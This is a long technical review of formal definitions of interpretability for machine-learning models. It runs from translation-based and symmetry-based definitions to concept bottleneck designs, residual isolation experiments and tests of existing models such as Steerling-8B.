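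The next step is alignment, which selects the translation that matches the user's meanings, either during training or afterwards. It is needed because several translations can be sound, including the swapped one that underlies a reasoning shortcut.

The last part is a predictor that computes the output from the translated concepts. It should be sparse, so that each step uses few concepts, and compositional, so that simple steps combine into a complicated one. Both properties reduce the number of checks. A table for ten yes-or-no concepts has 1,024 rows. If the predictor combines the concepts two at a time, it needs nine steps with four rows each, or 36 rows. This works only for outputs that can be built up from pairs, such as "all ten are present".

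When the concepts don't contain enough information, the plan also allows the predictor's parameters to depend on the input, so that the model can use different rules for different pictures. This makes the model more expressive, but nobody can tell in advance which rule it will apply to a new picture. Barbiero and colleagues therefore suggest a fixed memory of rules from which the model selects one each time. A user could check 20 rules over ten concepts with 20,480 comparisons. The February paper illustrates the idea with a thermostat that has 365 knobs, of which only one works each day, and a light that shows which one. Donald has to think about only one knob at a time. But in a neural network, another network selects the rule, and checking the rules doesn't check that selection.

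The blueprint at least partly supports the group's claim that their definition is actionable, because the definition gives a reason for each component. Compression shortens the check, alignment ensures that the translation is sound, and sparsity shortens the check further. The group has also released a software library, PyC's *pytorch concepts*, with ready-made encoders and predictors.

The result looks much like a concept bottleneck model with a simple predictor, which designers could already build in 2020. The blueprint explains why such a model has these parts and adds detail about the last one. It does not specify which concepts to use, how many a given user can handle, or whether that user would follow a chain of nine steps more easily than a table. The paper supports the blueprint with examples and the theorem, but reports no experiment in which people tried to predict the outputs of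 a model built this way.

### Earlier formal definitions

Related definitions already existed, so the group's complaint that the field lacked a formal one needs some qualification. The oldest comes from logic. In 1953 Alfred Tarski and his colleagues called one theory interpretable in another if some translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second. For example, one can interpret arithmetic in set theory by translating each number as a particular set, which makes "1 + 1 = 2" a provable statement about sets.

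Barbiero and colleagues took the idea of a translation from Tarski and describe their definition as a special case of his. In slides for a 2025 summer school, they add that Tarski's version comes with "strings attached". Some of these conditions are useful. Logicians require a translation to preserve the logical structure of formulas, so "A and B" has to become the translation of A joined by "and" to the translation of B. This prevents a translation from assigning each formula whatever meaning makes it provable. The basic 2025 definition places no such restriction on its translation τ, and the paper adds one only when it introduces concepts.

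The nearest precedent is from 2023. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, asked when a person can safely transfer the names of their own concepts to a model's variables. They imagine the person turning a knob for one concept, such as the temperature of a piece of metal, and watching which of the model's variables move. In the simplest case their definition, which they call alignment, sets two conditions:

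- each of the model's variables responds to only one of the person's concepts, and
- on average, it always rises or always falls as that concept increases.

A variable that records temperature in Celsius and one that records it in Fahrenheit would each meet both conditions. A variable that mixed temperature with shape would fail the first condition, and one that shuffled the temperature scale would fail the second. These conditions exclude leakage and most of the translations that make the 2025 definition trivial.

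Marconato and colleagues also drew a commuting square, but theirs is about interventions. A person can change a variable, work out the consequences and translate them into the model's terms, or translate the change first and then use the model to compute the consequences. Both routes should give the same result. This requirement comes from causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. The square can fail to commute even if every variable has the right name. For example, a person knows that heating metal changes its colour, but a model that treats temperature and colour as unrelated will predict no colour change when the metal is heated.

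Barbiero and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition does not require causal models. This makes it easier to apply, since a designer rarely knows the full causal structure behind a set of photographs. But it also makes the definition less demanding, because a model and a user could agree about every photograph and still disagree about what would happen if someone changed the object in it.

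In the 2023 paper, structure also reduces the number of checks. Matching ℓ yes-or-no concepts to a model's variables may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples if the variables mix the concepts together. If the variables are aligned, changing each concept once is enough, so ten concepts need about ten changes instead of as many as 1,024 examples. Marconato and colleagues are also more cautious about what their condition achieves. They say perfect alignment is not sufficient for understanding, since people can be inattentive or overloaded, and not strictly necessary, since small differences in meaning seldom prevent communication. For example, someone who uses a model to sort apples needs it to share their idea of "red", but perhaps not of "blue".

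*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) is a third precedent, which *Foundations of Interpretable Models* does not cite. It also proposes a way to train a model. It defines system B as δ-interpretable by system A on an input if their outputs differ by less than δ. Here δ is a distance, whereas Dhurandhar and colleagues use the same letter for a ratio of errors. The degree of interpretability is the share of inputs on which the definition holds, which is similar to the "spectrum" proposed in 2025.

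Pan and Zhang's definition has no translation, but it has a stricter version in which every intermediate result in B must be close to some intermediate result in A, in the same order. A network that recognised a 4 from a corner and a crossing stroke would satisfy this version if a person recognised the 4 the same way. The stricter version comes closer to comparing mechanisms than the 2025 equation does, because two systems that reach the same answer by different steps can fail it.

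Pan and Zhang then explain why nobody can apply the stricter version to people directly. A person may see a 4 as a corner crossed by a line, as a vertical stroke attached to a plus sign, or simply as a 4. There may be infinitely many such processes, nobody can describe the space they belong to, and little is known about how the brain carries them out. So instead of comparing the processes, Pan and Zhang train a network one layer at a time, show a user which parts of the pictures each unit responds to, and ask whether the unit corresponds to something meaningful. They freeze the units the user accepts and retrain the rest, with a penalty for resembling the accepted ones, until the user has accepted every unit or finds no more to accept.

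On handwritten digits, the resulting network was right 98.4% of the time, the same as an ordinary network. On coloured digits, it was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the ordinary network. Its units responded to colours, lines at various angles, and shapes such as the corner in a 2 or a 4.

Pan and Zhang also expected such a network to be harder to fool with small changes to the pixels, since these don't fool people. Under one kind of attack at its weakest, it still classified 32.1% of the coloured digits correctly, compared with 8.8% for the ordinary network and 19.0% for a network trained only to keep few units active. At twice the strength, all three fell below 4%. On the plain digits, the weakest attack left their network with 79.1% accuracy, the ordinary network with 71.2% and the network with few active units with 77.7%, so most of the benefit there came from having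 few active units rather than from the user's choices.

This work is a counterexample to the claim that no earlier mathematical definition had led to a design, but its definition and its training method are only loosely connected. The training method uses δ only to compare units with concept detectors saved from an earlier network, and never measures it between the network and a person. For people, it relies on a user's opinion that a unit looks meaningful. The 2025 definition has the same difficulty with h, which stands for the way a particular user reasons, because nobody can write that function down for a radiologist reading an X-ray.

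## The four-symmetry definition of 2026 and the objections to it

Under the 2025 definition, a network would be fully interpretable to someone who had memorised its answers to 1,000 photographs, if those were the only possible inputs. Yet that person could not say how the network would respond to a new photograph. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and colleagues still require the user and the model to reach matching answers, but as one of four conditions.

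The other three symmetries come from 2025, when the group proposed compressing the input, translating its variables soundly and simplifying the predictor as ways to make the comparison practical. In 2026 it made them part of the definition.

In mathematics, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property unchanged, as turning a square by 90 degrees leaves its outline where it was. Each of the four conditions names something that has to stay the same:

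- Inference equivariance is the 2025 condition that the user and the model reach matching answers.
- Information invariance requires that compressing the input into a few variables preserve what the input reveals about the output.
- Concept-closure invariance requires that translating a word not change which objects it describes.
- Structural invariance requires that the model compute its output from the concepts in a form the user can reason with.

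All of these conditions except information invariance refer to the user. A model must satisfy all four to be interpretable, which is another way the new definition is stricter than the old one. The group had described interpretability as a matter of degree, but under the 2026 wording, a model that breaks one condition on a single input is not interpretable.

### Structural invariance

A user's hypothesis class is the set of functions the user can reason about. A nurse used to adding up points may have a different class from a lawyer used to if-then rules. Structural invariance requires the function that maps concepts to the output to belong to the user's class. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that linearity, monotonicity and sparsity are not first principles of interpretability, because each is a structure that suits only some users.

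The exclusive-or function shows what happens when the class is too small. It takes two yes-or-no concepts, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user can reason only about functions of the form

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

b must be 0 to match the model when both concepts are absent, and w₁ and w₂ must both be 1 to match it when only one is present. No other values fit these three cases. The user therefore expects an output of 2 when both concepts are present, but the model gives 0.

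Another user can also reason about a line that bends once:

y = a·x₁ + a·x₂ − 2a·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The last term is zero unless both concepts are present. The output rises by a as the number of concepts present goes from 0 to 1. The bend then adds −2a to the slope, so the output falls by a as the number goes from 1 to 2.

| x₁ | x₂ | a·x₁ + a·x₂ | Bend | Output | Output if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
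| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | a | 0 | a | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | a | 0 | a | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2a | −2a | 0 | 0 |

The last column is exclusive-or. For yes-or-no concepts, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁ · x₂, so a user who thinks of the two concepts as interacting has the same function in mind. If the other conditions hold, the model is interpretable to the user who allows a bend but not to the one who doesn't, even though both understand the two concepts perfectly.

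The linear user could still predict every output by memorising the four rows. That would satisfy inference equivariance but not structural invariance, and the number of rows doubles with every extra concept. The number of bends needed can also grow with the number of concepts. If the output is 1 whenever an odd number of concepts is present, three concepts take two bends and ten take nine.

Adding a concept to the vocabulary can have the same effect as enlarging the model class. If the model has a concept called "exactly one of the two", its output only has to copy that concept, and a user who can follow linear models can follow it. But the encoder now combines the two inputs, where the user can't see it. Debot and Marra's linear models used their side channels in much the same way. Structural invariance therefore rules nothing out until someone fixes both the vocabulary and the class.

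The usual way to guarantee the condition is to restrict the model before training, for example to linear or monotone functions. Barbiero and colleagues also recommend models with explicit dependencies between concepts, because these are more flexible and a user can examine each dependency separately. Both approaches fix the model's form for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

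The paper gives a recipe for assembling such models. The blocks are probability distributions that link concepts to other concepts, and operations that copy or discard a variable. The designer can chain blocks together or place them side by side. Mathematicians call such a system a category. Chaining linear blocks produces another linear function, but chaining nonlinear blocks can produce a function more complicated than any of them. For example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 has one bend, but applying it twice gives a function that rises and falls twice, with three bends. A user who can follow each block may therefore be unable to follow the whole model, unless working through it block by block is enough for their purpose.

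### Alignment, intervention and counterfactuals as Bayesian inversion

Defining a class of models doesn't tell anyone how to use one. Barbiero and colleagues consider three uses: fitting the model's concepts to the user's, changing a concept by hand, and asking what the model would have done in a different case. They argue that all three are forms of Bayesian inversion, which means working back from an observation to the probabilities of whatever could have produced it:

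P(cause | observation) ∝ P(observation | cause) · P(cause)

In a model that detects bone spurs in knee X-rays, for example, the "causes" for alignment are possible settings of the encoder's parameters, and the observations are a radiologist's labels. Suppose settings A and B are equally probable at first. For an X-ray labelled "spur", the probability of a spur is 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. The label therefore raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. Further labels would narrow the choice in the same way.

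For an intervention, the unknown is the concept itself. Suppose the trained encoder gives a new X-ray a 0.8 probability of showing a spur, but a radiologist who is right 95% of the time reports that there isn't one. The weights are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for a spur and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for no spur, so the probability of a spur falls to 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%. In Koh's concept bottleneck models, the radiologist's label replaced the prediction. The group treats this as a special case, in which the designer discards the encoder's estimate, starts from equal probabilities and takes the label as certain. The general version is useful because radiologists make mistakes.

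Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose the model's grade is 1 point for a spur plus the points for other wear, which the user can't see. If a patient with a spur has a grade of 2, the user first infers that the other wear is worth 1 point. The user then removes the spur in a copy of the model, and finally computes the new grade with the other wear unchanged, which is 1. If several amounts of wear were compatible with the original grade, the first step would give a probability for each.

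One algorithm for computing such probabilities could in principle serve all three purposes, and existing results about its accuracy would carry over. But Bayes' rule does not distinguish observing something from changing it. Suppose half the patients are old, and that spurs and narrowed joints each occur in 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones, independently within each age group. Observing that a patient has no spur suggests that the patient is young, and lowers the probability of a narrowed joint from 50% to 32%. Deleting the spur from the model by hand should leave that probability at 50%. The group's method gets this right because the intervention first cuts the link between the concept and its usual inputs, but choosing which links to cut requires causal knowledge.

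Counterfactual claims need still more support. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that such claims about large language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because they depend on a model of what stays fixed when something else changes. A designer who has built a knee model from known blocks is better able to verify them, at least when they concern the grade the model would have given. The model may still be wrong about the medical question of whether the patient's knee would be healthier without the spur.

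### What the definition excludes

Several well-known methods fail the conditions.

| Method | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution, which scores how much each input affected an output | The scores don't let the user work out the output, and the model behind them remains unrestricted |
| Decision trees on pixels | A rule such as "pixel 312 is brighter than 0.4" has a simple form but contains no concept the user knows |
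| Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as a few active features from a large set | The features need not match the user's words, and the rest of the network may combine them in any way |
| Concept models with unrestricted predictors | The concepts may be correct, but a neural network turns them into the answer |

These exclusions are reasonable for a person with an ordinary vocabulary and limited time, but they do not follow from the symmetries alone. The paper allows the user to be another AI system, which might handle a decision tree on pixels easily. It rejects sparse autoencoders and unrestricted concept models because their hypothesis spaces do not satisfy "any interesting structure", but every function belongs to some class, and whether a structure is interesting depends on the user.

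The group has not applied the last exclusion consistently. Koh's X-ray model should fail because it passes its ten concepts through a three-layer neural network. But in a later comparison of methods in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues cite Koh's paper and mark concept bottleneck models as meeting the corresponding condition by design. They may have meant the simpler version that Koh used for birds, which has a single layer of weights. If the group that wrote the definition can classify one design both ways, other researchers will probably disagree about harder cases.

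The exclusion of sparse autoencoders has some independent support. Joshi and colleagues point out that many different sets of features can reproduce a network's activity about equally well, so a name that fits a feature in one set may fit nothing in another. But they draw the milder conclusion that researchers should constrain and evaluate sparse autoencoders better rather than discard them. The two positions are compatible, because an engineer can use a sparse autoencoder to find a fault in a network that fails the definition of an interpretable model. The exclusion would count against the definition only if people took it as a judgement of what is worth using.

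Joshi and colleagues warn that favouring symmetries that people can interpret could produce a "streetlight effect", in which researchers overlook parts of a model that affect its behaviour but match no familiar concept. The term comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They illustrate the problem with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. The difference shows up only when someone tests them with a magnet. They also mention chess grandmasters who improved by studying concepts that researchers had extracted from a machine. A definition based on the players' vocabulary could include these concepts only after the players had learned them, so it would have given nobody a reason to look for them.

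Barbiero and colleagues also exclude models that violate a structure required by their domain, and this exclusion does count against the definition. Their example is medical risk scores, where monotonicity is critical. An unconstrained neural network is then not interpretable for that domain, however accurate it is. But a model can be easy to understand and medically wrong. The pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk would break a rule that asthma may only raise the risk. If that model were a short list of points, a doctor could read it and see the fault immediately, which is a large part of why people want interpretable models. Calling it uninterpretable confuses what a user can follow with what an expert should accept. Gambhir and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the fit with domain knowledge as a matter of explainability.

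### What changed between January and June 2026

In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Barbiero and colleagues called a definition actionable if it provides principles for deriving rules for building models and reasoning with them. By June, they also wanted the definition to "lead to testable conditions", and offered their framework as a way to verify that a model complies with safety standards and regulations.

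The addition is an improvement because a designer who follows a rule needs to know whether it worked. It also makes the complaint about earlier definitions harder to defend. The June version says they do not describe how interpretability can be formally tested. That is untrue of Dhurandhar's δ. It is also untrue of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition, unless "formally" excludes experiments with people.

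Some of the four conditions are easier to test than others. An engineer can often confirm structural invariance by reading the architecture, and the answer then holds for every input. Testing concept-closure invariance requires comparing the model's use of a word with the user's, normally on a sample. Estimating how much information a few variables preserve about an output also requires a sample, and can be difficult when the input is an image. Similarly, a regulator could verify that a cancer score never falls when the concept "tumour" becomes more probable, but would still need test images to check whether the model recognises tumours.

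### The three objections that the group answers

The most sweeping objection is Murphy's claim, quoted by Barbiero and colleagues in 2025, that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. The 2026 paper attributes this view to a literature in which writers list desirable properties such as modularity, simplicity and stability without agreeing on principles, and many think interpretability depends on the user and the task. Christoph Molnar takes a milder position in his textbook chapter *Interpretability*, calling the term difficult to define mathematically and offering definitions in words, such as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's result.

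The group replies that a definition can be universal and still refer to the user, as three of its four symmetries do. This answers the argument from relativity well. "Affordable" can mean "costs no more than the buyer's budget" for every buyer, even though one buyer can afford a house that another can't. Murphy's "never" is also a prediction that would be hard to support.

The rest of the reply is weaker. Barbiero and colleagues say they have found a few principles from which the properties on those long lists can be derived, yet they close by calling on the research community to show that existing properties and evaluation criteria follow from the symmetries. Until someone does so, the paper has shown that a universal definition is possible in form, but not that this one covers what people mean by "interpretability".

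The group also considers the objection that symmetries may not be enough. For example, researchers have no agreed formal account of "simple", so nobody can check whether the four conditions capture it. Later work may also uncover properties that need a different framework. The group replies that the symmetries were designed to cover properties already under discussion, and that the framework can be extended. Someone who identifies a new property can ask whether it requires another symmetry or a refinement of an existing one.

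Being able to add symmetries is good for a research programme, but if any counterexample can become a fifth symmetry, the hypothesis that four suffice can never be refuted. The number has already changed. The group's next paper has three symmetries, and in it Barbiero and colleagues list whether further fundamental symmetries are needed as an open question, which is a more candid answer than the original reply.

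Joshi and colleagues raise the related objection that the framework doesn't specify how breaking a symmetry leads to a particular failure. Suppose a model's predictor has two bends and its user can handle only one. The definition classifies the model as uninterpretable to that user, but it doesn't predict how often the user will be wrong or whether the mistakes will matter. An experiment could establish the connection by comparing models that differ in only one symmetry and recording the errors people make with each. Without such results, a designer who can satisfy only three of the four conditions has no basis for choosing which to give up.

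The third and last objection is that the mathematics will put people off. The paper relies on category theory and on string diagrams, which draw probabilistic models as boxes joined by wires, and few interpretability researchers know either. Barbiero and colleagues reply that rigour always makes work somewhat less accessible, and that an example is enough to convey the idea behind each symmetry.

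Unfamiliar mathematics is not evidence against a definition, and the examples do convey the ideas. The exclusive-or example needs only school algebra. But the group also asks other researchers to map their methods to the symmetries and state which ones they assume or violate. That requires everyone to apply the conditions in the same way, and intuition from examples may not be precise enough, as the two verdicts on concept bottleneck models suggest.

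### The user's hypothesis class is assumed

None of these replies explains how a designer finds out which functions a user can reason about. Structural invariance takes that class of functions as given. A mathematician can prove that a model is linear, but the model is interpretable to a radiologist only if she reasons well about linear functions, which the proof does not establish.

Extreme cases are easy to decide. Barbiero and colleagues observe, for example, that no human can meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions. But designers have to choose between five conditions and fifteen, or between a bend and a table, and the definition doesn't help them.

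The experiments described earlier suggest guesses about the class can be wrong. In the apartment-price study, people who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the value of a bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms, which a weighted sum can't express. In the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, weights worked better for wines and rules worked better for mushrooms, which suggests the class may depend on the subject as well as the person.

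A designer could measure the class, at least roughly. To find out whether someone reasons linearly about two concepts, a researcher could show them the output when neither is present and when each is present alone, then ask them to predict the output when both are. In the exclusive-or example, a linear reasoner would answer 2. Other answers would point to other classes, though people may also change how they reason as they see more cases. In the group's later paper, Barbiero and colleagues separate the formal properties of a model, which they say need no user study, from the choice of premises about the user, which they leave to user studies and qualitative analysis. Under this division, a proof of structural invariance depends on premises that need experimental support, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's demand for tests with people applies to those premises.

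## The Standard Interpretable Model: from definition to working language models

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero et al., June 2026) sets out a procedure for turning a user's need into a network that an engineer can train. The designer states the need, expresses it as a symmetry, and defines a quantity that is zero when the symmetry holds. The engineer then either penalises that quantity during training or builds a network in which it is always zero.

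Their simplest example, which doesn't involve interpretability, is a model whose output must not depend on the order of its two inputs. This symmetry requires that f(2, 3) = f(3, 2), and likewise for every other pair, so the quantity to measure is the gap between the two sides. The function 5a + 4b gives 22 for (2, 3) and 23 for (3, 2), a gap of 1. An engineer can add the gap to the training error, so that training reduces it. Alternatively, the network can process both inputs in the same way, add the results and compute its output from the sum. A sum doesn't depend on order, so the gap is then zero for every pair.

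For interpretability, the procedure starts from three needs, which replace the four symmetries of the group's previous paper:

| What the user needs | What has to stay the same | What an engineer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Words keep their meaning | The order in which a word ranks objects | Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round |
| The output depends only on shared concepts | The output, if the input changes but no concept does | How much of the output's sensitivity the concepts leave unexplained |
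| The user can follow the reasoning | The form of the function from concepts to output | How far the function departs from that form |

### Measuring meaning and dependence

In this theory, a word like "red" has a meaning because people can say which of two objects is redder. The model may use any scale that ranks objects in the same order. If a person scores two pictures −0.9 and 0.8, cubing the scores gives −0.729 and 0.512, which keeps the order, while squaring them gives 0.81 and 0.64, which reverses it. The engineer can't observe a person's scores directly, so they collect rankings and penalise the model for each pair it puts in the wrong order. The penalty ignores pairs that look equal to the person, so the model may distinguish two greys that its user can't tell apart.

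To check dependence, the engineer compares how the output and the concepts respond to small changes in the input. The gradient of each output must be a linear combination of the concepts' gradients. Suppose the input is three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the only concepts are z₁ and z₂. The function z₁ + z₂ passes, but z₁ + z₂ + z₃ fails because changing z₃ changes the output without changing either concept. Its gradient is (1, 1, 1), which has a squared length of 3. The concepts account for 2 of that, so the violation is 1/3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

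A third concept that depended on z₃ would reduce the violation to zero. In general, if there are as many independent concepts as input dimensions, no direction is left over and every function passes. The condition therefore excludes fewer functions as the vocabulary grows.

### From averaging to a linear network

Suppose the user can reason only about straight-line relationships. A simple operation identifies the functions that suit this user: step a distance δ to either side of a point c and replace the function's value there with the average of the two values,

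[φ(c + δ) + φ(c − δ)] / 2

When c is 2 and δ is 0.5, the two values for φ(c) = 3c + 1 are 8.5 and 5.5. Their average is 7, the same as φ(2). For φ(c) = c², the two values are 6.25 and 2.25. Their average is 4.25, but φ(2) is 4. Averaging leaves any linear function unchanged and turns c² into c² + δ².

Dividing the shift by δ²/2 gives, for small δ, the second derivative φ″(c), which measures how sharply the function bends. For c² the shift is δ², so the second derivative is 2 everywhere. The constraint for this user is therefore

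φ″(c) = 0

The only functions that satisfy the constraint at every point have the form φ(c) = θ₀ + θ₁c. If the last step of the network has that form, it meets the constraint before training starts, and training only has to find θ₀ and θ₁. With more than one concept, the constraint also has to cover mixed derivatives, because the product x₁ · x₂ from the exclusive-or example is straight along either axis but isn't linear.

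The equations depend on the user. If someone can consider only a few concepts at a time, the derivative with respect to every other concept must be zero, but the function of those few can take any shape.

### Encouraging a property or guaranteeing it

If the engineer uses penalties, training minimises

L(f(z; θ), y) + λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂ + λ₃C₃

where L is the usual error, each C measures how far the model violates one of the three needs, and each λ is the weight on that penalty. Barbiero and colleagues also derive the training steps from mechanics, by treating the parameters as a particle that moves over a landscape of errors and penalties. The derivation ends in gradient descent with momentum, which engineers already use, so the analogy does not add a new way to train.

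A penalty acts only on the inputs where the engineer applies it. Suppose every training example has a concept value below 1, and the network learns φ(c) = c up to 1 and c + (c − 1)² beyond it. The function is straight on the training data, so the penalty is zero. At c = 3, a user who expects the line to continue will predict an output of 3, but the model gives 7. A network whose last step is linear cannot curve away from the line outside the training range like this.

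The group demonstrated the difference by training small networks on four points, each a pair of numbers. One network was penalised for violating the dependence condition at a single location, (0.7, 0.8), and another had an architecture that guaranteed the condition. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the penalised network met the condition at that location about as well as the other network. Elsewhere, its output still varied in ways that the concept did not explain, while the output of the network with the guarantee was an exact function of the concept everywhere.

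Penalties are still useful when a strict form would be too limiting. In another experiment, the researchers fitted a curve to noisy data and raised the weight of the penalty on bending from 0.00001 to 10. The curve became steadily straighter, so a designer can use the weight to balance fitting the data against keeping the function simple.

Architecture can guarantee dependence and form, but the paper has no equivalent guarantee for meaning. Its formula for a concept finds the shortest weight vector that scores the higher-ranked member of every training pair exactly 1 above the other. If a redder picture differs from a less red one by (2, 1) in the network's representation, the weights are (0.4, 0.2), because 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. A new picture that differs from another by (1, −3) then scores 0.2 lower, and if a person finds it redder, the model has ranked the pair backwards.

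The proof for this formula covers only the training pairs, and only if their differences are independent of one another. Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless summarise their experiments by saying that building in the symmetries makes them hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. That is true of dependence and form, but they acknowledge that none of the several dozen methods they compare builds in meaning, and they call doing so an open problem.

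One experiment showed that ordinary accuracy is a poor way to check meaning. Suppose a person scores two objects 0.50 and 0.51. A model that answers 0.51 and 0.50 has tiny errors but reverses the order, while one that answers 5.0 and 5.1 has large errors but keeps it. In the experiment, each point had a random concept score. An ordinary network came closest to the scores but reversed the most pairs, while the network built from the ranking formula reversed the fewest. Because the scores were random, the experiment could test the networks only on pairs they had seen.

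### Tests on existing models

Researchers can also use the three constraints to measure models that were not designed to satisfy them. To test meaning, the researchers took an image of a handwritten digit and made copies with increasing amounts of red. They then used three vision-language models, which process both images and text, to rank the copies by redness. With CLIP, they compared each image with the word "red". With Moondream2 and Qwen2, they had the model choose the redder of two images at a time and took the majority of three answers.

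All three models departed significantly from the correct order, and they usually disagreed with one another. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the two images swapped places. This matters because designers often use such models to label concepts for training instead of paying people to do it.

Moondream2 made the most mistakes, but the researchers repaired its ranking without retraining it. They made reference images, sorted them by redness, and matched each test image to the reference image that the model represented most similarly. Ranking the test images by their matches gave a perfect order. The model's image encoder evidently contained the information, and the error arose when the model turned it into an answer. The repair needs reference images in a known order, which are easy to make for redness but much harder for "sarcasm" or "high risk".

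Barbiero and colleagues tested whether a language model's predictions depend on its chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. They prompted Qwen2.5, an older model, to reason before predicting, and measured how much of the predictions' sensitivity to the input the reasoning could account for. The violation was consistently above 0.8, where 1 is the worst possible score. They conclude that chain-of-thought alone is not enough to make a model interpretable, which agrees with earlier studies they cite in which the written reasoning was unfaithful. But the score describes responses to very small changes in the input. A more direct test would be to delete or replace a step of the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

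### Steerling-8B

The largest model in the study was Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, an eight-billion-parameter language model that computes its output from concepts. Just before it predicts a token, which is a word or a piece of one, the model splits its internal state into three parts. The first is a weighted sum of about 33,000 named concepts, such as "blockchain-based digital assets". The second is a weighted sum of about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model found during training. The third, the residual, is whatever remains.

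Because the last step is linear, anyone can divide a token's score exactly among the three parts. A score of 3.0 might consist of 2.0 from named concepts, 0.7 from unnamed ones and 0.3 from the residual. An engineer can also strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining.

The names come from an automated procedure described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A language model tagged millions of passages with short phrases, producing nearly 14 million different tags. The company's researchers grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labeled about 11 billion passages of training text with the resulting concepts.

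To find how many of the named concepts the model uses for a prediction, Barbiero and colleagues ranked the concepts by how strongly each was active and added them to the calculation in that order. With about 500 of the 33,000 concepts (1.5%), the violation of the dependence condition fell below 0.1. This is stronger evidence than the same score with all the concepts would have been. If the model's internal state has 4,000 dimensions, 33,000 concepts could cover every direction, and any output would then pass, whereas 500 directions chosen at random would cover only an eighth of the dimensions.

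The researchers left the unnamed concepts out of this analysis, so the result does not show how much of the complete model's prediction passes through named concepts. The 500 are also the most active concepts for a given text, and they may differ for another text. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that even 500 are too many for a person to inspect. When they switched off all but the 16 most active concepts, so that the prediction depended only on those, it became less accurate.

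### Residuals that leave the concepts alone

Language models need something like a residual because concepts capture little of what determines the next word. Knowing that a story is about a sad dog, for example, isn't enough to predict whether the next word is "the" or "was". *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that concept models could compete with opaque ones at classifying text, but described generating text as more challenging.

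An ordinary residual, like the side channels of earlier concept models, can learn to make predictions that the concepts could have made. Suppose a model identifies apples from two concepts, "round" and "size", and a residual that responds to texture. If texture is easier to learn from, the residual soon predicts apples well, the error becomes small, and the concept part stops improving. Barbiero and colleagues propose two conditions to prevent this.

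Isolation requires that the residual have no effect on how the concept part learns. Training the whole model and then removing the residual has to give the same concept part as training without a residual. The engineer can guarantee this by training the concept part on its own error, then letting the residual learn only to correct the result:

full output = concept part (held fixed) + residual

For example, suppose the correct score for an apple is 10 and the closest the concepts alone can get is 7. With isolation, the concept part gives 7 and the residual adds 3. If the two parts were trained together, the training loss would depend only on their sum, so the concept part might give 1 and the residual 9.

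Consistency requires that when a user changes a concept by hand, the full model's score changes by the same amount as the concept part's score. If setting "round" to zero lowers the concept part's score by 0.5, it must also lower the full model's score by 0.5. A residual computed only from the input would satisfy this exactly, because changing a concept by hand doesn't change the input.

Consistency makes the effect of a change predictable, but not the final answer. Suppose a positive score means "apple", and for one apple the concept part scores −2 and the residual adds 5, for a total of 3. Removing "round" lowers the total to 2.5, as the user expects. The model still answers "apple", although the concept score was negative from the start.

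### Small language models trained on stories

To compare these designs, the group trained five small language models on a collection of simple stories. Each model had four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and trained on 5,000 batches of 64 passages. Four of the models each used 623 concepts.

| Model | What determines its output | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Anything in the text | 4.21 |
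| Concepts only | 623 concepts | 4.92 |
| Free residual | Concepts and an unrestricted residual | 9.78 |
| Steerling-like | Concepts and a residual, with isolation and consistency encouraged in training | 6.07 |
| Isolated residual | Concepts and a residual, with isolation guaranteed and consistency encouraged | 6.02 |

All four concept models learned their concepts through a penalty, so their concepts aren't guaranteed to keep their meaning on new text. The labels came from an automated procedure modelled on Steerling-8B's, so the group's warning about labels made by other models also applies to its own experiment. The researchers trained the step from concepts to tokens on the labels instead of the model's estimates to prevent leakage.

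The researchers measured accuracy by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The model with only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of the opaque model, so it typically gave the correct token less than a tenth of the probability that the opaque model did. Adding a residual closed most of this gap. The free residual and the Steerling-like model had perplexities within a small factor of the opaque model's, and Barbiero and colleagues describe their own design, with the isolated residual, as matching the opaque model. When they switched that residual off, perplexity returned to the range of the model with only concepts, as isolation requires.

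The experiment also tested whether users could still steer the models through concepts. Changing concepts in the isolated model had most of the effect it had in the concept-only model, and about twice the effect it had in the model with a free residual. The effect was the same with the residual on or off. When the researchers switched on a group of related concepts, the probability of that group's associated tokens more than doubled in both the isolated model and the concept-only model. The increase was smaller in the model with a free residual.

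The Steerling-like model had the weakest average effect but was the best at suppression, with the probability of the associated tokens falling almost to zero. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to intervene in this model's early layers, while in the other models they changed the concept values directly.

These results are good evidence for isolation. A designer can add a residual without weakening the concept part, and can recover that part at any time.

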